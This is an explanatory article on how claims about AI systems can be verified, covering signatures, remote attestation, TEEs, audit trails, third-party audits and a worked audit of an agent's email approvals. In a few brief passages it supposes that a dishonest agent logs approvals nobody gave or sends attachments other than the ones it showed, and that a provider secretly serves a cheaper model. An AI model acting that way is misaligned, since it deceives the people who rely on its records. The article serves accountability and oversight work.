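# Verifiable claims about AI systems: signed attestations, audit trails and third-party checks

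## What a verifiable claim is and where the idea comes from

A verifiable claim about an AI system is a statement about the system or its developer that someone else can check against evidence. AI companies make statements to customers, regulators and one another about which model answers a request, what an automated agent did last month, or how a safety test came out. Most people who rely on these statements cannot see for themselves whether they are true. The methods for checking them come partly from cryptography, which supplies signatures, logs that reveal tampering and proofs of computation, and partly from older institutions such as the financial audit.

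Suppose a company announces that the model it serves to customers is the one that passed a published safety test. To verify this, an outsider would need evidence that the test took place and gave the published score, and a way to tell the tested model apart from every other version. They would also need a reason to think that the company's servers now run that version for all customers, not only for those who might check. This last point is hard to establish from outside because customers of a commercial model choose it by name and get back only text. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting model substitutions, points out that a provider could answer a tenth of the requests with a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one, without any single response revealing the swap.

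### Who claims, who checks and who relies

The company in this example is the claimant. Once someone examines its claim, it is also the audited party, a term that includes the systems the company controls. The checker examines the evidence and may be a government inspector, a private auditor, an academic or a piece of software. The relying party is whoever acts on the result, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy the service or an insurer deciding what to charge for covering it.

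*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a formal version of this arrangement, in which one computer checks the state of another over a network. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which issues the internet's technical standards. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises that evidence under a stated policy, and a "relying party" applies its own policy to the verifier's result. A bank's computer, for instance, might refuse to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. The check and the decision are separate. A verifier may confirm that a machine runs version 4 of a program, as its owner said, and a bank that requires version 5 may still turn the machine away. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness,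 a quality of that system that is a reason for or against the choice.

One party can hold more than one role. A company that tests its own model and announces the result is both claimant and checker. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has fared in other industries.

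The company often has good reasons not to publish everything and let people check its claims for themselves. The trained model is a trade secret and may be the most valuable thing the company owns. A full description of the safeguards would help anyone trying to get round them, and records of how people use the system contain private conversations. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and add that much of the material needs an expert to interpret it. Publication would also leave part of the opening claim unsettled. *API-TAIL* tested services offering Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two models that anyone can download. A customer of such a service can inspect the advertised model in full and still not know which model wrote the reply.

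So the company needs ways to let others verify particular facts without disclosing all the underlying material. It can let an auditor examine the private material and publish only a conclusion. It can also use cryptography to commit publicly to certain facts while keeping the material private. The basic tools for this are hashes and digital signatures.

### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added at the end, it begins ef537f25. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can, in practice, find two files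 with the same hash or work back from a hash to an unknown file.

A hash therefore serves as a fingerprint. A company can publish the hash of a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes without revealing anything about the model's contents. If an auditor then tests a file with that hash, everyone knows which file the result applies to. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses this property to audit secret software. In its design, an auditing program takes in private source code, runs checks whose settings are public, and reports the code's hash and the verdict of each check. Readers learn which checks the code with that hash passed without seeing the code itself.

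Because a hash does not show who published it, a publisher can add a digital signature. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies these signatures for the US government. Each signer has two mathematically related numbers called keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the message. The recipient computes the message's hash again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it.

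RSA is one of the signature methods that NIST approves. With very small numbers, you can do the whole procedure by hand. Suppose a testing laboratory has the public key (33, 3) and the private key 7, and the statement "Model M passed test T" has the hash 4.

- To sign, the laboratory raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16, the signature is 16.
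- To check, the recipient raises 16 to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder. Since 16³ = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4, the answer is 4, which matches the hash of the statement.
- If someone has changed the statement to "Model N passed test T", its hash will be some other number, say 9. The signature still leads to 4, and the check fails.

A forger would need the private key, and anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work it out. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, and the security of the method depends on the difficulty of factoring numbers of that size. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.)

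According to *Digital Signatures*, a short guide on NIST's website, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The arithmetic shows only that somebody holding the private key signed exactly this content. The recipient has to learn in some other way that the public key belongs to the laboratory. A thief with a copy of the private key can produce signatures as good as the laboratory's own, so the standard makes the security of the system depend on keeping private keys secret.

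The procedure does not check whether the content is true. If Model M failed test T and the laboratory signs "Model M passed test T" anyway, the signature still verifies. This limit is well known among people who write standards. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a format for digital versions of documents such as diplomas and licences, warns that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The recipient still has to decide whether to believe the issuer. *Position* (2026), which proposes standard risk records for AI systems, likewise says that cryptography guarantees that a record is unaltered, but that its truthfulness needs outside validation.

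A signature on a false statement is still useful to the person deceived, because the signer cannot easily disown the statement and the recipient can show it to a court or a regulator. *Position* argues that signed records make deception riskier in this way, by letting others prove that a claim is false rather than merely dispute it.

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. The signer may be a person, an organisation or a machine. In remote attestation, a processor signs a description of the software it has loaded.

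### Integrity and completeness

Most claims about AI systems concern many events, so the evidence for them is usually a record with many entries. Such a record can fail in two separate ways. It lacks integrity if anyone has changed its entries since they were written, and it lacks completeness if any event that should be in it is missing.

Suppose the company in the opening example ran its safety test five times. The model failed four times and passed once, and the company signed and published only the record of the pass. The record has perfect integrity, and the statement "the model passed the test" is true in a narrow sense, but a reader who saw all five runs would draw a different conclusion. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets outsiders determine whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

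Financial auditors have long distinguished between occurrence (the events in the record really happened) and completeness (the record holds every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from the auditing standard ISA 315 and applies it to the logs of AI agents. In one of the paper's constructed examples, an agent's signed log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows that four left the agent's account. Inspecting the log alone could not have revealed the fourth. A checker can test a record's integrity with the record itself, the right keys and perhaps an earlier summary held by someone else, but needs another source of information about what happened to test completeness.

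### The 2020 research programme

The study of verifiable claims about AI as a distinct subject largely began with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, and its authors came from about thirty organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Intel and several universities. They first planned to write about trust in AI development in general but narrowed the subject, partly because reviewers thought they were overreaching.

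Brundage and colleagues were concerned about a gap between principles and evidence. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, their practical implications were often unclear, and outsiders had few ways to tell whether a company followed them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technology, laws and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They also worried about competition, because a developer that cannot verify whether its rivals are taking care has a reason to take less care itself.

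"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof that a system has some property. The idea draws more on safety engineering, where the operator of a nuclear plant may have to submit an "assurance case" before a regulator will certify the plant as safe. An assurance case starts with a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and links each to evidence by an explicit argument. Any claim left without justification counts as an assumption. In the opening example, a test report would support the claim that the model passed, but quite possibly nothing would support the claim that customers receive the same model.

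The report proposed ten mechanisms, each aimed at a particular obstacle to checking.

| Group | Mechanism | Obstacle and proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot see enough to check a developer's claims. A task force should work out how to conduct and fund independent audits. |
| Institutions | Red team exercises | Developers overlook ways to attack or misuse their systems. Dedicated teams should play the attacker, and developers should share their methods. |
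| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | People outside a company have little reason to hunt for faults in its systems. Developers should try paying them for what they find. |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Companies prefer to report successes. They should also publish cases in which systems did harm or nearly did. |
| Software | Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of how people built and ran them. Standards bodies should set requirements for safety-critical uses. |
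| Software | Interpretability | It is hard to verify claims about a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Research on this should aim to be useful to auditors. |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training data can expose personal information. Developers should share tools that limit the exposure and measure them against common standards. |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Ordinary processors offered protected areas for sensitive programs, and specialised AI chips did not. Industry and academia should develop equivalent features. |
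| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Developers had no standard way to report how much computing power a project used. At least one laboratory should account for a project in detail. |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Academics could not afford to reproduce or stress-test industry's results. Governments should pay for more computing power. |

Some entries on the list produce evidence directly, while others, such as money for academic computing, put more people in a position to examine it. Brundage and colleagues discuss completeness only briefly. They note that a company that regularly shares incidents shows that it finds and admits some of them, but that it would take further mechanisms to show that it shares them all. They add that measuring compute could help, because an auditor who finds that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project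 may have found undisclosed work.

The report modelled its idea of an audit trail on the flight recorder. It defined an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing as well. Nuclear power and other industries already had standards, such as IEC 61508, that prescribe which trails a safety-critical system must leave, but AI had none. AI developers could already produce plenty of records, from code changes to logs of training runs, but had not agreed on which to keep or in what form. The report mentioned that designers of such standards should weigh efficiency against completeness and protection from tampering, but did not discuss how to achieve either.

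To deal with confidentiality, the report proposed third-party auditing, in which an independent body gets privileged and secure access and reports whether the claims are accurate. The auditor could be a public body with power to impose sanctions, a private firm of experts, or another kind of organization. The report acknowledged that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems and that it was unclear who would pay. It also said that governments and civil society would have to hold the auditors to account. One suggestion was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to provide the oversight that achieves them.

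The section on secure hardware comes closest to the example of the served model. Secure enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments, isolate a program from the rest of the machine it runs on. The report said remote attestation could then assure customers that a cloud service is not "running a less powerful model than advertised". The loss of speed and accuracy looked tolerable in small trials. One system that trained an image classifier inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against 12.3 minutes without protection, and reached an accuracy of 90.8% against 92.4%. But that trial used a small model on an ordinary processor, while large models ran on specialised chips, and each new chip design would need a new investment in security. Researchers had also already broken some of the assumptions behind existing enclaves.

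Brundage and colleagues expected the ten mechanisms to leave some problems unsolved. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. For example, a score on a particular safety test is far easier to check than the claim that a system is safe. Someone also has to do the checking, and even when a claim is found to be false, the people it harmed may lack the power to respond. The first of these limits seems the hardest to overcome, because better cryptography does not address it.

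Several of the proposals have since become practice or law, at least in part. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime but, as Zhao observes, does not specify which records would settle any particular claim. The requirement starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An international standard for AI logging has reached its final draft. Outside auditors now examine leading AI companies, but Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information, and that deeper access usually came through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In hardware, one standard use of the attestation architecture described by Birkholz and colleagues is to require a device to prove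 its state before a manufacturer releases a machine learning model to it.

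## Wording a claim so that records can settle it

A company can keep every log that the AI Act requires and still make claims that no log could settle. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email client, and tells its clients "our agent is safe". The statement does not specify which harms count, how rare they have to be or what period it covers, so two careful checkers could read the same records and disagree without either making a mistake.

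A firm's claim that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends is too vague for records to settle. Approval might mean a click in the agent's chat window or require signing in somewhere else, and one approval might cover a single email or a batch of twenty. The firm also hasn't said whether the claim is about last month's emails or how it set up the agent, or where it keeps the approvals. If a checker found an email with no approval attached, the firm could reply that a different rule applied that week.

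### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when the parties have specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to meet, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which links possible findings to verdicts

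Fixing these in advance stops the operator from later choosing whichever reading the records best support. The writers matter because a checker's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it doesn't name a policy.

Many claims about agents have the form "every action of this kind met this policy", and Zhao defines three verdicts for them. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as an approval, the records can show this only if the log that should hold it is complete for the relevant time. The claim is supported if every action in scope conformed and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

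A claim is much easier to contradict than to support. One bad email contradicts a claim about a thousand, but supporting the claim requires accounting for every email. It also requires evidence from outside the agent's own log, because the log cannot establish its own completeness.

The "undecidable" verdict comes from an earlier framework by an overlapping group. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) judged single actions and proved that no one can decide from a log whether an agent complied with a policy if the policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains. For example, even ten million entries without a recipient field cannot show whether the agent emailed only approved recipients.

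### What the method takes from financial assurance

Accountants have long worked this way. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), governs checks on statements other than historical financial accounts. Before accepting such a job, the practitioner must determine that the criteria are suitable and expect to be able to obtain the evidence. Suitable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If either condition is not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must turn the job down unless the law requires them to accept it. The practitioner may not agree to change the terms later without reasonable justification, or ignore evidence gathered before the change.

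One of the standard's model statements reads "ABC's governance structure conformed with XYZ criteria during the period", which names an organisation, a set of criteria and a time. In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Zhao takes occurrence and completeness from ISA 315. Occurrence also requires that the recorded events "pertain to the entity", according to the standard's wording as set out by ACCA, a professional body for accountants. This requirement matters in the email case below.

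The three verdicts resemble the conclusions of an assurance report, but they are stricter. An auditor who finds errors asks whether they are material, meaning large or important enough to matter to the report's users. If the errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor can approve the statement "except for" the problem. Under Zhao's rule, one stray email in ten thousand contradicts the claim, because the claim uses the word "every". A firm that wanted to claim 99 per cent compliance would need a different decision rule. Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, and does not present the verdicts as assurance opinions.

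### The March emails

Zhao's worked case examines one claim against five sets of evidence, called states A to E. The records were constructed for teaching and no agent was involved, so the case illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence that it works in practice.

A firm's agent may read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy P-7, version 3, covers external emails with attachments. Each of these emails must fall within a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A separate authorization server issues the grant, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient. A permission that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count.

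The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of P-7, and three records should be enough to settle it.

| Record | Writer | Supplied by | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The operator | Lists each email with its recipient, attachment hash and any grant |
| Grant log | The authorization server | The identity team | Shows who approved which recipient and attachment, and when |
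| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | The IT department | Shows what left the firm, with attachment hashes that the gateway computes itself |

The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. An agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without contradicting it. The IAASB raises a similar concern about partial engagements, and suggests that practitioners consider whether the organisation is leaving out more significant activities with worse results. A reader of the March claim should ask the same question.

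The five states lead to different findings:

- **State A** has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any domain, although the task involves one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration shows what an agent could do and contains no record of any email.
- **State B** has matching records for the email tx-19. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and hash agree throughout. This email met P-7, but the March claim still needs a match for every other delivery.
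- **State C** concerns tx-23, which went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log holds a confirmation from its chat window but names no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers it. The email violated P-7 and the March claim is contradicted.
- **State D** concerns tx-31. The agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. This email is undecidable. A grant may have existed, so an auditor who reported a violation would be making an error.
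- **State E** is the earlier example of a valid signed log that lists three emails when four left the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth, but its status is still undecidable, because people also use that account and one of them may have sent it.

The extra part of "occurrence" matters in the last state. The gateway's entry shows that someone sent the email, but not that the agent did. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the email came from the agent. An email from the agent would contradict the claim, provided the grant log was complete, while the claim would not cover an email from a person.

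All three records come from inside the firm. Zhao counts the gateway and the server as independent because only the agent and the team that runs it are being audited. That is reasonable for a manager checking on a colleague's project, but a client who doubts the whole firm would want at least one record from outside it, such as from the recipients' mail servers.

### Why a click is not a grant

The verdict in State C depends on what counts as approval. The user may well have clicked "confirm" and meant to send the email, which would be approval in the ordinary sense. The March claim is still contradicted, because P-7 requires a grant.

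The policy has good reason to call for a grant, because the agent's own interface records the click, and that record is only as reliable as the software being checked. A faulty or dishonest agent could log a confirmation that nobody gave, or show the user one attachment and send another. With a grant, the person signs in to a separate server, which makes its own record of the approval. Because the grant in P-7 names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a checker can compare what the person approved with what the gateway delivered. Zhao likens this to the common financial control under which one person approves a payment and another makes it.

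Engineers who write internet standards have reached a similar view. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how agents could use OAuth, the widely deployed system that lets one program act for a user without the user's password. They write that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be bound to a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The server can do this by sending a request to the user's phone, but they note that the existing protocol for such requests is not well suited to agents that need approval halfway through a task. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group has adopted the document, but it remains a draft. Another draft, *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (2026), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, would have the server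 add cryptographic proof of the user's confirmation to the token it gives the agent.

A grant still cannot show what the person understood. People can approve requests on a phone as carelessly as in a chat window, and asking them to approve every action may make them more careless by teaching them to accept whatever the machine proposes. Zhao therefore prefers to have people approve a limited batch of actions through the server, since an auditor can still check that approval.

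### Six common claims

Zhao applies the same approach to six claims that operators often make.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records for the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as the approval step, that match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
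| "Every external action is logged." | Each action with the details that determine its effect, matched in both directions with an independent record that all such actions must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant from the authorization server that covers each action and its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
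| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text and version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and links between entries, checked against a checkpoint that another party holds, and a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
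| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (permissions beyond what a task needs). | The exact versions tested, a comparison with a trivial method on each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

Existing guidance would leave some of this evidence unrecorded. Kasselman and colleagues propose minimum audit fields that include the action requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email, so a firm that logged only those fields could not settle the March claim. Guidance on documenting the agent has a similar gap. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) narrowed a planned documentation standard to datasets and models, although the original topic had left open the inclusion of whole systems. The resulting draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), by Amironesei and Dunietz, leaves systems to future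 work. Its templates therefore have no set place to describe an approval step, even though removing that step could change what an agent does more than a new model would.

For evaluation claims, Zhao gives a real example from CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped to write. It tests methods for spotting agents with excessive permissions on 1,187 configurations from six sources. A method that combined five rules scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. That is not much better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every configuration. By source, the combined rules scored between 0.411 and 0.961, and did slightly worse than flagging everything on two of the six. They scored highest on a source where a rule that looked only at the order of the listed tools scored a perfect 1, so that result may reflect how people built the dataset more than how good the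 rules are. A company that published only the overall figure would be telling the truth, but a buyer could learn little from it.

### How a safety case differs

The method can't use a claim like "our agent is safe", but safety cases are built around such claims. A safety case is an assurance case in which a developer argues that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

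In a safety case, the developer argues for a broad conclusion, and a reader judges whether the argument is good enough. An auditable claim is much narrower, and a third party checks it against records under a rule that everyone already knows. A safety case can use an auditable claim as a premise. For example, a firm might argue that its agent is unlikely to leak client documents partly because a person approves each one that leaves. The March audit could show that this premise is false. Even if the audit supported it, the reader would still have to decide whether human approval does much to prevent leaks.

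Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They think that work on frontier AI concentrates too much on whether a finished system is safe to release, while engineers in older industries build the safety argument from the start of design until the system is retired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems often lack. Auditable claims avoid much of this difficulty, mainly because they address an easier question.

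### Claims that turn on judgement

The method works best for rules that a machine could apply, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It cannot settle whether an email "discloses no identifying information", because reasonable people may disagree about what identifies someone. A firm could instead claim that a named reviewer checked each email under version 2 of its privacy guidelines before it went out. An auditor could test that claim, but would learn only whether the reviews took place.

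Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader with only the record of such a judgement and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may and may not be relied on for, work through it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Software can check whether a record has the right form, but a reader has to judge whether its answers are specific enough to use, and checking whether they are true requires evidence from outside the record. Whether the decision was right is a separate question.

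Brandes tested what automatic checks can catch by making 164 faulty variants of three invented records, each variant with a single defect. A standard format checker rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits were all blank. Brandes also examined 25 real explanations that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act for removing or restricting content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, but the results suggest that a legal duty to give reasons does not by itself produce usable ones.

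Even for simple rules, the "undecidable" verdict gives firms an incentive to lose records. In State D the firm lost a log, which may have spared it a finding that it broke its own policy. Zhao wants auditors to report the lost log as a separate failure, but leaves open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation. Assurance practice is somewhat stricter. Under the IAASB's standard, practitioners must refuse a job if the client proposes limits on the work that they believe would prevent them from reaching any conclusion, unless the law requires them to take it.

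Zhao has not tested the method in the field or in a laboratory. The paper also does not cover privacy or cases where one agent delegates work to another. It does outline a test of the method. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, and re-sign the shortened records. They would then measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly declared a claim contradicted, and how long each check took.

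## Signed statements about what software is running

An operator who claims that "the deployed agent is the one we documented" can show version identifiers in its run records, but the operator's own software wrote those identifiers. A client who doubts the operator would want a signature made with a key that the operator does not control. AI companies and chip makers already sign several kinds of statement, but people can easily infer too much from them. For example, a signature on a model file can show who published the file but not whether any server has loaded it.

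### Who holds the key

| What the signature covers | Who holds the signing key | Who can check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file, such as a model's weights | The publisher | Anyone with the file and the publisher's public key | Whether a given server runs this file |
| A running system | A processor, whose maker certifies the key | Anyone who accepts the maker's certificates | Whether the software is safe or well written |
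| A model's output or tool call | In current commercial services, the AI provider | The provider | Whether the provider ran the model it advertised |
| An audit result | The auditor, or the processor that ran the audit | Anyone with the auditor's public key or the maker's certificates | Whether the test was a good one |

Publishers have signed software for decades and can sign models in the same way. A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a swapped or damaged file. Guarding a private key for years is awkward, and Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids this by letting publishers log in with an ordinary account, such as a work email address. It issues a certificate that ties a one-time key to the account for a few minutes, then records the signature in a public log.

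Another open-source project, in-toto, covers the steps from source code to finished product. Each party that handles the software signs a statement listing the files that went into its step and the files that came out, and a checker can look for mismatches between one step and the next.

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) proposes similar receipts for the actions of AI agents. It reduces each action to a standard description of the tool, the operation and the target, and attaches any approval to the hash of that description. A reworded command therefore needs a new approval only if it does something different. The company that deploys the agent can sign the receipts, in which case the signing key belongs to the company being audited.

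### Signatures that only the provider can check

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models that are in use, according to how close each mechanism is to deployment. The ratings draw on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented by 22 May 2026. Two of the four, Anthropic and Google, sign parts of their models' output.

During a long task, a model writes reasoning between its tool calls, and the customer's program sends this reasoning back to the provider with the next request. Anthropic signs the reasoning so that its servers can confirm that Claude wrote it and that nobody has edited it since. Google does the same and also signs tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks the format of tool calls but does not sign them, and Amazon logs calls without signing them.

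Ansari describes these signatures as provider-authenticated rather than third-party-verifiable. They mainly protect the provider against customers who alter a conversation's history. Suppose a bank's agent pays the wrong account and the bank says the model chose the account number. The bank may hold a signed record of the tool call, but an outside investigator could not check the signature without asking the provider, which is a party to the dispute. If the provider published a public key and signed the model's name together with the call and its details, the investigator could check the record without the provider's help.

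Even then, the provider would be vouching for itself, and could switch to a cheaper model while still signing the name of the advertised one. Ansari separately lists a stronger mechanism, in which hardware issues a certificate for each output, tying it to the input, the model's weights and the configuration of the trusted execution environment (TEE). None of the four companies offered this, and Ansari's rating implies it is roughly five to ten years away. Ansari rates provider-only signatures as deployable now, although a second rater was one step more cautious. Amazon, OpenAI and Google also had tools for evaluating models, but none of them signed the results.

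### How a machine shows what it has loaded

In remote attestation, the processor holds the signing key instead of the company. Suppose a hospital will send patient notes to a cloud server only if the server runs version 12 of a summarising program inside a TEE. In the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, the server is the attester, the hospital is the relying party, and a verifier checks the server's evidence. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the chip maker, to vouch for the processor's signing key. It also relies on a reference value provider, often the software's publisher, to supply the measurements that an unmodified copy of version 12 should produce.

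A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The chip maker places a private key in the processor, where software cannot extract it, and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the protected environment starts, the hardware and the first software to load measure each further piece before it runs.
3. The summarising program creates a fresh key pair inside the TEE.
4. The hospital sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
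5. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the program's new public key.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. If everything matches, the hospital uses the public key in the report to set up an encrypted connection and sends the notes.

Many systems combine the measurements in a register. If the register holds the value R and the next piece of software is c, the new value is H(R ‖ H(c)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software that loads later can extend the register but cannot restore an earlier value. An altered operating system would therefore change the register's final value, because the machine measures the operating system before running it.

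The nonce prevents replay, in which an operator saves a genuine report while the server is running version 12 and presents it again after installing something else. A saved report contains an old nonce, so it fails the check. Birkholz and colleagues also allow timestamps for this purpose, but both sides then need reliable clocks.

Including the program's public key in the report also protects against a dishonest operator who passes along a fresh, genuine report from a good machine but sends the notes to a bad one. Only the program inside the attested TEE has the matching private key, so the bad machine could not read notes encrypted with the public key.

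Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) point out in *KNOX* that several verifiers can check the same report without trusting one another or the machine's operator. This suits regulators in different countries. Companies can also have a specialist check the report. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere uses a service called Intel Trust Authority to check the evidence from its encrypted model service before customers send any data. This makes the verifier independent of Cohere, but if the server uses an Intel processor, Intel both vouches for the chip and judges the report.

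### Connecting a measurement to readable code

A measurement is just a string of characters until someone connects it to code that people can inspect. The publisher of the summarising program could post the hash of version 12 beside source code, but the hospital would have to take the publisher's word that version 12 was built from that code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source according to the published instructions gets the same file, and so the same hash. Ordinary build tools don't guarantee this, because they often insert the time of the build or the names of folders on the developer's computer, and either one changes the hash.

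Someone also has to read the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how volunteers do much of this work for services that run models inside TEEs. One company, teemoon, has reviewed all of the dozens of software images that the service NEAR AI has released since July 2026. Its reviewers noticed that some internal controls had no password but missed two further flaws in the software. In November an attacker used these to run malicious code, even though the TEE itself worked as intended.

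A measurement describes software as it was when it loaded, so an attacker who takes over a running program may leave the measurement unchanged. Model weights are often loaded after the machine has started, in which case the attested program has to hash them itself and include the result in a report. Measurements usually cover the processor's firmware too, which lets a verifier reject machines with known flaws. This is useful because researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack TEEs, and a successful attack can produce false reports with valid signatures.

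The amount of software to inspect depends on the type of TEE. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had little memory. Developers had to write software specially for them, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. Newer ones such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing software can run there with little change, but the verifier must also measure the operating system, and the hospital must trust it.

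### Adding the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). If a TEE covered only the main processor, prompts and weights would lose their protection on reaching the GPU, so NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its H100 chip. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protected virtual machine typically verifies the GPU and then extends its protected area to include it. A customer therefore relies on at least two chips, often from two makers, and on the software that joins them.

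In 2025 that joining software was hard to find. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that linked a user's laptop to an H100 and an AMD processor in confidential mode. The group found no existing code for protecting the whole route between the laptop and the GPU, so it had to write its own. The laptop and the TEE agreed on a fresh secret for the session before attestation.

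Purely mathematical methods would avoid relying on chip makers, but they are far slower. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a server compute on data it cannot read. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second, which is too slow for practical use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an output, also slow models down by orders of magnitude.

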